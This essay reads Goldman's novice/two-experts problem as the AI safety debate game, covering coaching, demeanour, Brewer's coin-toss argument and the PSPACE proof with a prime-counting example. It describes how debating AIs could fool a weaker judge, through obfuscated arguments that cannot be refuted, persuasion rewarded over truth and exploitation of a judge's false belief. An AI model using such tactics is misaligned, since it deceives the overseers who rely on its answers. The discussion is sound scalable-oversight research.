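# Goldman's novice and two experts, read as a two-player debate game

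## What is the novice's problem, and what is the debate game?

In the novice/2-expert problem, two apparent experts contradict each other, and a layperson who cannot judge the matter must decide which of them to trust more. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge through one another, and Alvin Goldman (2001) gave it its usual form in *Experts*. In the debate game, which comes from AI safety research, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do names a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check directly. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes debate as one of the primary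 approaches to it.

### Two experts and one novice

The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where, as Goldman recalls, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. More recently, the philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, though he did not deny that the layperson can end up with knowledge. Goldman replies that if the trust is blind, the layperson seems to have no rational justification for it, which is also a kind of scepticism. He looks for evidence that would make the trust less blind.

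*Expertise* (Goldman 2016) illustrates the novice's problem with an everyday example. Serena has just moved to town and needs a winter coat. Two acquaintances claim to know about clothes, but one recommends Ozzie's and the other recommends Izzy's. Serena has no opinion of her own and is willing to defer, but she doesn't know which of them to trust.

Two restrictions make this harder. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to train in the field before the decision is due. The novice also cannot use their own opinions about the subject to judge the experts, because they either have none or do not trust the ones they have. Scientists are in a much better position to judge each other because they can rely on their own opinions. A physicist can compare a colleague's claims with her own views, or ask a third physicist whose views she has already compared with her own.

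Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. It is an open question whether a novice can check experts in a similar way, since experts claim to understand a subject rather than to have seen an event. To succeed, the novice needs only good grounds for giving one expert more credence than the other, and need not accept either view outright.

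Some philosophers of testimony hold that people have a default right to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents as true, provided it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even without special information about their reliability. Everyone in this dispute can agree that evidence about the speaker may cancel the default. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener may well be right to believe the voice, until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

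With two experts, the default fails for a simpler reason. If one asserts a claim and the other denies it, the default gives the novice the same kind of reason to believe each of them. The novice can see that the two claims exclude each other, so it cannot be right, all things considered, to believe both, and the default favours neither speaker. A reason to favour one has to come from something the novice learns about these two people or about what other people think. This holds whether or not Burge and Foley are right about testimony in general, so Goldman can leave their dispute unsettled.

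### What an expert is, and what a novice can check

Goldman defines expertise in terms of truth. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Since someone could meet this condition just by avoiding a few common errors in a field where nearly everyone is wrong, Goldman adds an admittedly vague threshold: the expert must hold a substantial body of true beliefs. The expert must also have the skill to use this knowledge to answer new questions. Reputation is not part of the definition, because a charlatan may have an undeserved one and a knowledgeable newcomer may not have one yet.

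So if two people disagree about the main questions of a field and one of them is largely wrong, that person is not an expert in this strong sense, however many papers he or she has read. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, which covers someone who merely knows the evidence and the state of opinion thoroughly. He mostly writes of "putative" experts, because the novice can't be sure that either of them is a genuine expert.

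Other philosophers dispute the definition. Grundmann, in *Experts*, imagines a man who knows no advanced mathematics but whose friend, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers any question he asks. The man can produce many true mathematical beliefs, but he still isn't a mathematician. The objection looks strong if the definition is meant to capture what the word "expert" means. It matters less for the novice's problem, because someone who wants the right answer would do well to trust him over a rival who guesses, even if this man isn't an expert.

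The definition describes what the novice is looking for, but the novice cannot use it to find an expert, because a novice who could count an expert's true beliefs would not need the expert. In practice, it matters which statements the novice can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. The novice may not understand the statement, or may understand it but be unable to check it. A statement is exoteric if the novice can find out whether it is true.

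Whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on a person's position, and it can change. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. The prediction was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but it will be exoteric for anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day. An expert's argument usually relies heavily on premises that are esoteric to the novice at the time. The novice is also badly placed to judge how well those premises support the conclusion, and the rival expert will commonly say that they support it poorly.

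Goldman then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might nonetheless have:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- the agreement of other putative experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", people in a position to rate experts, with degrees and other credentials included;
- signs of interests or biases that might distort what either expert says;
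- the experts' track records, meaning how often each has been right before.

Goldman does not claim that the list is complete, and he thinks track records may be the best of the five criteria where novices can get them. Levy (2024) says in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that these criteria became the template for later work. He argues that philosophers should drop the problem because using the criteria as Goldman intends would take the expertise that novices lack.

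A debate most directly supplies the first item on the list. Goldman thinks it can reveal dialectical superiority, in which one expert answers her rival's points while the rival leaves hers unanswered. He distinguishes this from mere debating skill. In the coat case, he suggests that Serena could have her two acquaintances debate each other, which he expects to be feasible because little about outerwear is arcane. In a technical field, she might have to go by the speakers' enthusiasm or glibness, which are poor guides.

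### The rules of the debate game

Irving and colleagues started from the problem of supervising AI systems. People can train a system by rating its answers if they can recognise a good one. When the flaws become too subtle for the rater to notice, a second system could point them out. But the rater may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism must also be open to criticism, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until the rater, who acts as judge, can decide. The simplest version goes as follows.

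1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible.

The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most games. The debaters improve through self-play, with copies of one model taking both sides, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, the system can skip the debate and answer a user's question with only its opening answer, as in step 2. The hope is that training against attacks on its answers will lead the system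 to open with one that can survive them.

Several other techniques are also called debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the judged game from methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. Those methods have no weaker party choosing between two advocates, so they have little bearing on Goldman's novice.

The standard example is a question about where to go on vacation. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The game continues until one debater resigns, believing no further statement would change the judge's mind.

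The game does not end when the judge feels certain, because a debater may still raise a point the judge has not considered. In the example, the judge might have thought Bali was obviously right until Alice mentioned the passport, and then felt just as sure of Alaska until Bob mentioned the expedited service. The judge could follow each point once a debater had made it, even without having thought of it beforehand.

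The debate leaves out much that is relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. A debater may not switch branches. If Alice had answered the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii instead, she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can still be evidence about the whole tree, provided that strong opponents chose it, each steering towards the arguments it expected to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) concedes that if debaters are bad at predicting which lines of argument will win, they will miss important points and the answers will get worse.

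The case for the debate game rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, they hope, two debaters who have each found their best strategy against the other will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They prove that an idealised judge can settle any question in the large class that computer scientists call PSPACE when both sides play optimally, but they describe the central claim itself as an empirical matter, to be tested setting by setting. Debate clearly can't help if the two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, because the judge has nothing to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a less obvious obstacle, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can sometimes produce, with little effort, a dishonest argument that the opponent has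 no efficient way to refute, and in those cases the central claim is false.

### How the parts match

The judge takes the novice's place, and the debaters take the experts'. The question they are asked is the disputed question, and their opening answers, Alaska and Bali, correspond to Ozzie's and Izzy's rival claims. OpenAI's public announcement of the game, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes an experiment even closer to Goldman's case, in which two human experts in some field argue before a layperson and one of them is told to lie.

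The designers want the dispute to narrow, step by step, to a claim simple enough to judge directly. In Goldman's terms, the debate should move from esoteric statements to an exoteric one.

Goldman's problem and the debate game also differ in how they treat prior opinions. Goldman's novice sets aside any opinions about the subject, whereas the judge in the vacation example uses some, including a preference for warm weather. Real judges may even know the right answer already. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so that prior knowledge is not mistaken for an effect of the arguments.

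Goldman's experts also disagree before the novice meets them, whereas the debaters hold no position until the game begins, when each picks the answer it expects to defend best. Irving and colleagues consider this freedom a strength because neither debater has to defend a falsehood, as a lawyer with a bad case might. Both debaters may pick the same answer. If honesty is the winning strategy, strong debaters should often do so, since a debater who contradicts a true statement would lose. Goldman's problem does not arise in those games because the debaters agree. Experimenters often remove this freedom. In their own first tests, Irving and colleagues fixed in advance which side would be honest and which would lie.

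An expert witness may have a financial stake in one verdict, and a novice who learns of it can lean towards a rival who has none. In the debate game, both debaters have the same single stake, which is winning the verdict. The judge's instructions mention truth, but debaters are rewarded for truth only as far as the judge can recognise it. If polish swayed the judge, the same training would teach debaters to be polished.

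The comparison raises two questions. The first is how much of the evidence on Goldman's list is available to a judge who has only the debaters' words. The second is whether the theorems and experiments give any assurance that a winning debater won because it was right, since Goldman feared that a skilled debater could look like the better expert.

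## When is outarguing a rival evidence of being right?

A novice who listens to two experts argue may side with one of them because that expert's argument was good. If the argument was too technical to follow, the novice may instead side with whoever seemed to argue better. Goldman thinks novices can seldom rely on the merits of the argument, so he hopes debate will help them mainly through what they can learn from how the experts argue.

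### Following the argument

A hearer has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification when they believe a conclusion because they are justified in believing the argument's premises and in thinking that those premises strongly support it. A legal example shows how rarely a novice gets this far. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon 2018) describes Bob, a chain-smoking electrician with a family history of lung cancer, who worked for 18 years around industrial chemicals called PCBs. Bob now has lung cancer and blames the PCBs. Two respected toxicologists find his claim plausible, citing studies that link PCBs to cancer in mice and others that reinterpret data on human populations. Two equally well-credentialed doctors have read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion. The story is lightly altered from a real dispute that came before the US Supreme Court.

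The link between PCBs and cancer in mice is esoteric to a juror, and so is how much that link implies about an electrician. Novices also don't know most of the defeaters (facts that would undermine an expert's argument if known) or the experts' replies to them.

Goldman agrees with Hardwig that the novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but thinks the novice may have reasons to believe that one expert has better grounds for her view than the other has for his. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice believes a conclusion because its defender's performance in the argument suggests that she is the better expert.

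Goldman calls an expert dialectically superior when she has an apparent rebuttal for everything her rival offers and the rival has none for what she offers. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman considers this pattern a reasonable though inconclusive sign that the expert with the rebuttals has more information, a better method of using it, or both.

Outarguing a rival may reflect debating skill rather than knowledge, because the novice sees only apparent rebuttals. The novice can ignore how charming an answer is and check only which points received one, but someone who can invent a plausible reply to anything will still look just like someone who knows the replies.

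### From performance to truth

Indirect justification requires two inferences. The novice first reasons from the experts' performances to their expertise, by asking what would best explain the difference in performance. The novice then reasons from greater expertise to a higher probability that the expert's conclusion is true. Either inference can fail even if the other succeeds.

The inference from performance to expertise fails when something else explains the performance better. A lawyer may have rehearsed one expert for weeks. The other expert may be a fine toxicologist who has never had to argue in public, or may think an objection too silly to deserve an answer. Goldman is particularly wary of novices judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply. Quick replies may suggest that an expert already knew the objections and had thought them through. But skilled debaters and well-coached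 witnesses can look better informed than they are, so he calls using this kind of evidence a very delicate matter.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer discusses much the same topic as "demeanour". Goldman reports that Brewer thinks demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and still is in adversarial legal systems. Such a market makes demeanour less reliable because people with weak evidence have the most reason to pay for a persuasive manner.

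Learning that an expert was coached undercuts the inference from her performance to her expertise, but it does not show that she is wrong. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished undercutters, which take away the force of a reason for a claim, from rebutters, which are reasons to think the claim false. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, explains undercutters with Pollock's own example. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If we then learn that a red light is shining on it, the reason loses its force, although the object may still be red.

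An expert can be wrong about the single question the novice has to decide. Goldman defines expertise in terms of true beliefs, which helps make the inference from expertise to truth look safer, but his definition covers a whole field. Someone can be right about most of toxicology and wrong about PCBs. Also, an expert who answers every objection in a debate has mainly shown that she knows the evidence and the objections. That would make her an expert only in Goldman's weak sense, and she could still be wrong about the main questions in the field. So a debate may be much better for exposing someone who doesn't know the field than for finding out which of two well-read people is right.

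The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, Walton reports, cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance, and concludes that it is a fallacy to argue for a claim on the ground that an expert says so. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If he is right about a field, even a debate that reliably showed which expert knew more would give a novice little evidence about which one was right. For example, if the more knowledgeable of two experts who contradict each other is right only 55% of the time, a novice who knew for certain which one that was should still be only 55% confident in that expert's answer.

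But Mizrahi's evidence concerns judgments made under uncertainty, and it would be odd to extend it to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Walton himself replies that a layperson should ask critical questions about what an expert says rather than simply accept or reject it. He admits that this is hard. People tend to defer to experts, and a clever sophist can exploit this by making anyone who raises a doubt look presumptuous. A second expert helps because they know which questions to ask and don't look presumptuous asking them. The novice can then see whether the first expert answers.

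### What coaching does to the evidence

Goldman uses a simple Bayesian approach to work out how much agreement among experts is worth as evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely it would be if a claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The same comparison can be used to put a number on the evidence from a debater's performance.

Suppose exactly one of two experts, A and B, is right, and a novice initially thinks each is equally likely to be. Suppose also that A outargues B in 60% of the disputes in which A is right and 20% of those in which A is wrong. In 200 disputes, 100 with A right and 100 with A wrong, A would outargue B 60 times when right and 20 times when wrong. A novice who sees A outargue B should therefore be 75% confident (60 out of 80) that A is right.

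Now suppose someone coaches A. When A is right, the coaching makes no difference, because A already had good replies. When A is wrong, the coaching supplies replies that sound good, and A now leaves B without an answer in 50% of those disputes. A then does this 60 times when right and 50 times when wrong, so the novice's confidence should rise only to 60 in 110, or about 55%, even though the debate may look the same as before.

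Other invented figures show what else can happen.

| Situation | A leaves B unanswered when A is right | A leaves B unanswered when A is wrong | Confidence in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Coaching helps A only when A is wrong | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Coaching helps A either way | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| The novice thinks it equally likely that A had the first kind of coaching or none | 60% | 35% | 63% |
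| The wrong side is usually better prepared | 30% | 70% | 30% |

Outarguing a rival is evidence of being wrong if experts who are wrong do it more often than experts who are right, and it is no evidence either way if both do it equally often. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how debating skill is distributed between the two groups. Winning would still be good evidence in a field full of brilliant debaters if only those who were right could find good replies, but it would often be misleading in a mediocre field if the few good debaters all argued for the wrong side.

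David Matheson's *Conflicting Experts and Dialectical Performance* (2005) is subtitled "adjudication heuristics for the layperson". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, so "trust the expert who answers the other's points" is useful if the right expert does this more often than the wrong one across the cases in which people use the rule, even if it sometimes fails. But a rule that works on average can fail badly in a particular kind of dispute, and a novice who has reason to suspect coaching should give it less weight.

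Nobody can tell from a single debate how often wrong experts in that field leave their rivals unanswered. The novice has to estimate this from what they know of the setting, such as whether anyone paid the experts to argue. Laboratory tests with competing experts can measure the rate, but only for the settings they imitate.

### Brewer's coin toss

Brewer reaches a much bleaker conclusion about judges and jurors in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). According to Dillon, Brewer considers four ways they might choose between scientific experts.

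A layperson might try to judge the science directly, but by hypothesis they don't understand it. They might look for violations of general rules of reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but only a small share of these are obvious to a layperson, and a mistake in a complicated statistical analysis usually isn't. An expert's demeanour has no particular connection with whether they have good grounds. That leaves credentials, which raise a regress, because a layperson has to know which institutions to trust before a degree means anything. Even if they solve that problem, the two experts' credentials often match. American courts make this more likely by screening experts' qualifications before they testify (Saks 2023), so opposing experts have normally passed the same test.

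Brewer concludes that when rival experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert choosing between them will on average do no better than a coin toss. He thinks this makes the resulting verdicts illegitimate, even when they are correct. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red, nobody would accept the finding, although it would be right about half the time. Brewer calls the requirement that courts avoid such arbitrary findings intellectual due process.

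Brewer's four options leave out a method that matters for Goldman's case. A juror can count the points each expert leaves unanswered without assessing the toxicology or relying on anyone's manner. The coin-toss conclusion follows only if this count is also worthless, which would require wrong experts to leave their rivals' points unanswered about as often as right experts do. Brewer's argument gives no reason to expect equal rates in general, though his point about the market for demeanour gives good reason to expect them to be close in court.

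Brewer has a better reply, because his complaint is about justification rather than accuracy. Even if experts who are right do answer their rivals more often, a juror may have no grounds for thinking so, and would then be relying on a good indicator by luck. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for justification. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by a reliable connection with the truth, even if the believer doesn't know about it. Internalists want the believer to have access to the grounds. Goldman tries to stay neutral in his paper on experts, but this part of his case depends heavily on which view is correct. For an externalist, a real difference in how often right and wrong experts answer could be enough. Brewer's standard for courts is closer to the internalist's, so a juror who met it would need some reason to think that being right makes it easier to reply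 in cases like this one.

Brewer proposes that one person wear "two hats", with both legal authority and competence in the basic tools of scientific analysis. Dillon objects that this won't work because cases involve too many sciences, so either judges and jurors would have to know everything or every field would need its own court. He would prefer an office of scientific experts inside the federal courts, with legal power to decide some technical questions before trial. Both proposals take the decision away from novices, so neither helps someone who has to decide as a novice.

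### Levy's case for giving up

Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and that the criteria are appropriate. Goldman wants them to give a novice who doesn't know whom to trust independent grounds for choosing well, but Levy denies that they can.

He thinks dialectical superiority only separates people who know an issue and argue well from people who don't. That helps little in the disputes that worry him most, such as the one over climate change, where sophisticated advocates can give smooth, superficially convincing rebuttals whether they are real experts or work for an industry. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He also suspects that these disputes persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies.

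This last remark points to a selection effect. A dispute in which one side soon runs out of answers is likely to end before it troubles many novices, so the disputes that remain tend to be ones in which both sides can keep answering. Levy argues that if track records easily settled a dispute, people would already have used them to do so, and the same seems true of debate. Even if right experts usually outargue wrong ones, their advantage may be much smaller in the disputes that novices face.

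Levy thinks that novices who try to judge whether a rebuttal is a real one commit a version of what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which experts pass judgment on questions outside their own field. A virologist does this when she decides for herself whether the economic costs of a lockdown outweigh its benefits. If trained scientists are unreliable when they trespass, novices are unlikely to be more reliable, and novices who realise this have a reason to distrust their own verdict. Levy also thinks the criteria can only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the main scientific academies will trust the experts they endorse, but someone who trusts the wrong institutions will end up trusting the wrong experts, even after applying the same criteria just as conscientiously.

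Levy's argument is persuasive about climate change but less so in general. He predicts that prepared debaters will always win, but makes an exception for genuine experts who also argue well, and how many experts do so will vary by field. He also allows, in a footnote, that judging between two competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. If so, the comparison with trespassing is too harsh, at least where the experts agree on a good deal. Still, his criticism counts heavily against a novice who knows nothing about the experts or the setting of their debate, because such a novice cannot tell which row of the table applies.

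Levy would rather change the environment than instruct the novice. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, societies developed regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges that could stand in for personal reputation. He wants similar arrangements to make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. In the coaching example, that would mean making it harder for wrong experts to perform as well as right ones. Goldman could welcome this, since his inference gets stronger as the gap widens between how often right and wrong experts perform well.

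### Ribeiro's answer for courts

Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, reviews proposals by Goldman, Brewer and the philosopher Ward Jones, and partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks no criterion, or set of criteria, would let non-experts decide rationally in every case where scientific experts conflict, but he does not conclude that they never can. He suggests that courts stop looking for a solution that fits every case and accept that reliability works differently in different kinds of testimony, and even in the same kind at different times.

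This is consistent with the numbers, since the gap between right and wrong experts may not be the same in forensic science as in economics. Before giving a debate any weight, a court can also ask how easily someone who was wrong could have performed as well in that field. A review of psychological research, *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, offers a starting point. It contrasts "show-it" performances of expertise with "know-it" ones, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are, and proposes the contrast as a guide to when people need to take more care in judging an expert. A courtroom debate can mislead because people can easily see the arguing but not the toxicology behind it.

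Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, likewise wants courts to rely on experts only in a limited way. He distinguishes a strong and a weak conception of experts' authority over what others should believe, and argues that only the weak one is appropriate in a court or anywhere else that reliance on experts can be publicly justified. A juror in Bob's case who sided with the toxicologists because they seemed impressive could offer little public justification. The juror would do better to say which objection the other doctors never answered, and better still to have some reason to think that they would have answered it if they could.

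## How can a judge settle a question that it cannot answer?

A juror who cannot check the toxicology has to infer which toxicologist knows more from how they argue. The judge that Irving and colleagues studied cannot work out the answer either, but the rules of the debate always lead to a final claim that it can check. If both debaters play as well as possible, checking that one claim settles the question.

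The proof uses computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them.

### From no advice to many turns

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H takes n² steps on a question of n characters, a question ten times as long takes a hundred times as many steps. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps does not qualify, because each extra character doubles the number of steps. The debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption too strong.

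If an electronic circuit has 100 on-off switches and one lamp, H can take a given setting of the switches, trace the signals through the circuit, and tell whether the lamp lights. This question belongs to P, the class of questions that a polynomial-time program can answer without help.

Now ask whether two such circuits ever behave differently. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, more than 10³⁰, so H cannot try them all. But if Alice knows a setting on which the circuits differ, she can name it, and H can try that one. H does not need to trust her. The class NP contains the questions for which an adviser can prove a "yes" in this way. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

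∃x. H(q, x) = 1,

where ∃x means "there is an x". An adviser is much less use when the answer is no. If the circuits always behave alike, Alice has no single setting that would prove it, and H has only her word.

A rival can fill this gap. Suppose the question is whether some circuit with at most 50 components does the same job as a given circuit with 500. Alice draws a small circuit, x. H can count its components but cannot tell whether it always matches the original. Bob, who wants H to answer no, looks for a setting, y, on which the two circuits differ. If he finds one, H tries it and Alice loses. If no such setting exists, whatever Bob names will fail the test and Alice wins. So the answer is yes exactly when

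∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∀y means "for every y". As Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, recounts, a very similar puzzle led Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer to this kind of question in 1972. They wanted to know how hard it is to tell whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Debates with a fixed number of turns correspond to the levels of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy, and each added turn moves up one level. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, up to some fixed power of it, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, and what state a simulated physical system will be in after exponentially many steps. Nearly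 all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains questions outside P. If it did not, H could answer every question in PSPACE without debaters.

Irving and colleagues compare the two lowest rungs of the ladder to familiar ways of training AI. A judge working alone corresponds to supervised learning, in which a system learns to copy answers that people can produce. A judge with one adviser corresponds to reinforcement learning, in which people need only recognise a good answer. Debate is meant for the higher rungs.

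### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. If Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, the player arguing for the correct answer can force a win.

Irving and colleagues prove it in two lines by relying on a textbook result. Every question in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ...", with polynomially many alternations and a polynomial-time check H at the end. Alice chooses the values that follow "there is", Bob chooses those that follow "for every", and the judge runs H.

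The textbook result has a proof that closely resembles a debate. A computer whose whole state fits in m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so it either reaches an answer within 2ᵐ steps or repeats a state and loops forever. Alice claims that the computer gets from its starting state to "yes" within 2ᵐ steps. The judge can't run that many steps, so Alice has to say what state the computer is in halfway through. If her claim is false, it must be false for at least one half of the run, and Bob picks that half. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. If Alice's first claim was true, she can give the real midpoint every time, and Bob never finds a false half to pick.

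A debate before a polynomial-time judge can only settle questions in PSPACE. A computer could go through every possible debate in turn to work out who can force a win, and it would only have to store the debate it was currently checking. That takes a polynomial amount of memory, which is what PSPACE allows.

### Counting primes with a rival

There are six prime numbers up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Irving and colleagues describe a debate that can settle questions like how many primes there are, even though the judge never counts them. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob has to say which half she got wrong.

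| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge does not know the true counts. It checks that 4 + 3 = 7, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2 and, in the last row, 1 + 0 = 1. Then it tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses.

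A different split would not have saved her. If the two parts don't add up to her total, the judge sees it at once. If they do add up and the total is wrong, at least one part must also be wrong. She could have claimed five primes up to 8 and two from 9 to 16, but then Bob would have challenged the first half. Her best opening is the true total, six, because she can then give the true count at every split. Whichever part Bob challenges, the debate ends at a number that she has described correctly.

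Each round halves the range in dispute, so a range of 16 numbers takes four rounds, and doubling the range adds only one more. In general, a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds. This counts as feasible because the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the length of the question, since writing down the number 2ⁿ takes about n binary digits.

To judge a debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would do a thousand additions and test one number of about 300 digits, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than 10¹⁵⁰. Bob still has to know which half is wrong, which is why the proof needs debaters with unlimited computing power.

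### Why one line of argument is enough

In the example, the judge tests only one of the sixteen numbers, 15. Bob never mentions the primes up to 8. The judge can ignore them because Bob could have challenged that half, and would have if the mistake had been there.

The general argument works backwards from the end of the game, starting with the judge's verdict on every possible complete debate. Alice can force a win from a position if it is her turn and at least one move leads to a position she can win, or if it is Bob's turn and all of his moves do. Repeating this step back to the start shows which debater can force a win, and the judge's rule ensures that it is the one with the right answer. If both debaters play perfectly, that debater wins, and the judge can determine this from the end of that single debate, much as a spectator can count the score of a finished Go game without understanding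 the moves.

A single path would be very weak evidence if an opponent had not chosen it. If a coin toss had picked the half to examine at each split, the debate would have reached 15 only one time in 16, and otherwise the judge would have checked a true claim. If the debate were about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, coin tosses would practically never find a single false claim by Alice.

The judge also relies on the loser having played well. When Bob wins, the judge has checked that Alice said something false about 15. But she might have started with the right total and then split it wrongly, so her loss shows that the total was wrong only if she would have defended a correct total without mistakes. When Alice wins, the judge has checked one true claim about one number, and has to assume that Bob would have found a false claim if there had been one.

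Irving and colleagues point out that a debate can also shorten an argument that has to run in sequence, where skipping branches does not help. In a proof of 1,000 steps, Alice can state what the first 500 establish, and Bob can choose which half to dispute. Ten such rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step.

### What "can choose a judge" means

The theorem starts from a problem and provides a judge suited to it. It therefore does not show that debate will lead a judge chosen in advance, such as a person with a certain education, to the truth.

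A judge might test every number correctly except 15, which it believes is prime. Alice can then win by saying that there are seven primes up to 16, because every claim Bob might challenge agrees with the judge's beliefs. If she truthfully says six, Bob can lead the debate to 15, which she has to call composite, and she loses. With strong debaters, the debate therefore reliably counts the numbers this judge believes are prime, and its mistake about 15 makes the total wrong every time.

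The choice of judge is also less demanding because one rule can serve for all of PSPACE if every question has the form "does this program, with this much memory, answer yes?" Checking one step works the same way for every program. The hard part is then writing a program that answers the original question. That is easy for counting primes, but nobody knows how to do it for whether PCBs caused an electrician's lung cancer.

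Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies. They also suggest that the PSPACE argument points to some threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, and they ask whether humans are above it. The proof covers only judges who apply the right rule without error, so it doesn't establish a threshold that a fallible judge could meet. They propose a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. That would help if the judges made different mistakes, but not if they all made the same one, such as believing that 15 is prime.

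### Referees, games and rival servers

The theorem is, in substance, 37 years older than the debate game. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that imaginary machines that can split into copies of themselves can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE when running in polynomial time. At some branches such a machine accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at others only if all do. They also pointed out the connection with winning strategies in games. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, restates their result in terms of two players with unlimited computing power who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. Fortnow likewise describes two players who take turns writing down bits, after which a judge determines the winner. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to play this game.

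Some later results make the second debater look less essential. Feigenbaum describes games in which one player has to convince a referee and the opponent only tosses coins. These games also reach exactly PSPACE, even if the referee must accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most a third of the time. Coin tosses work better here than in the prime example because the protocols first turn the question into algebra, so that one false value forces the player into false values almost everywhere. Random questions are then very likely to expose a lie. A judge who can put the question into this form therefore needs only one expert, even one who may lie, but a rival is useful when the judge has to take the argument roughly in the form the expert presents it.

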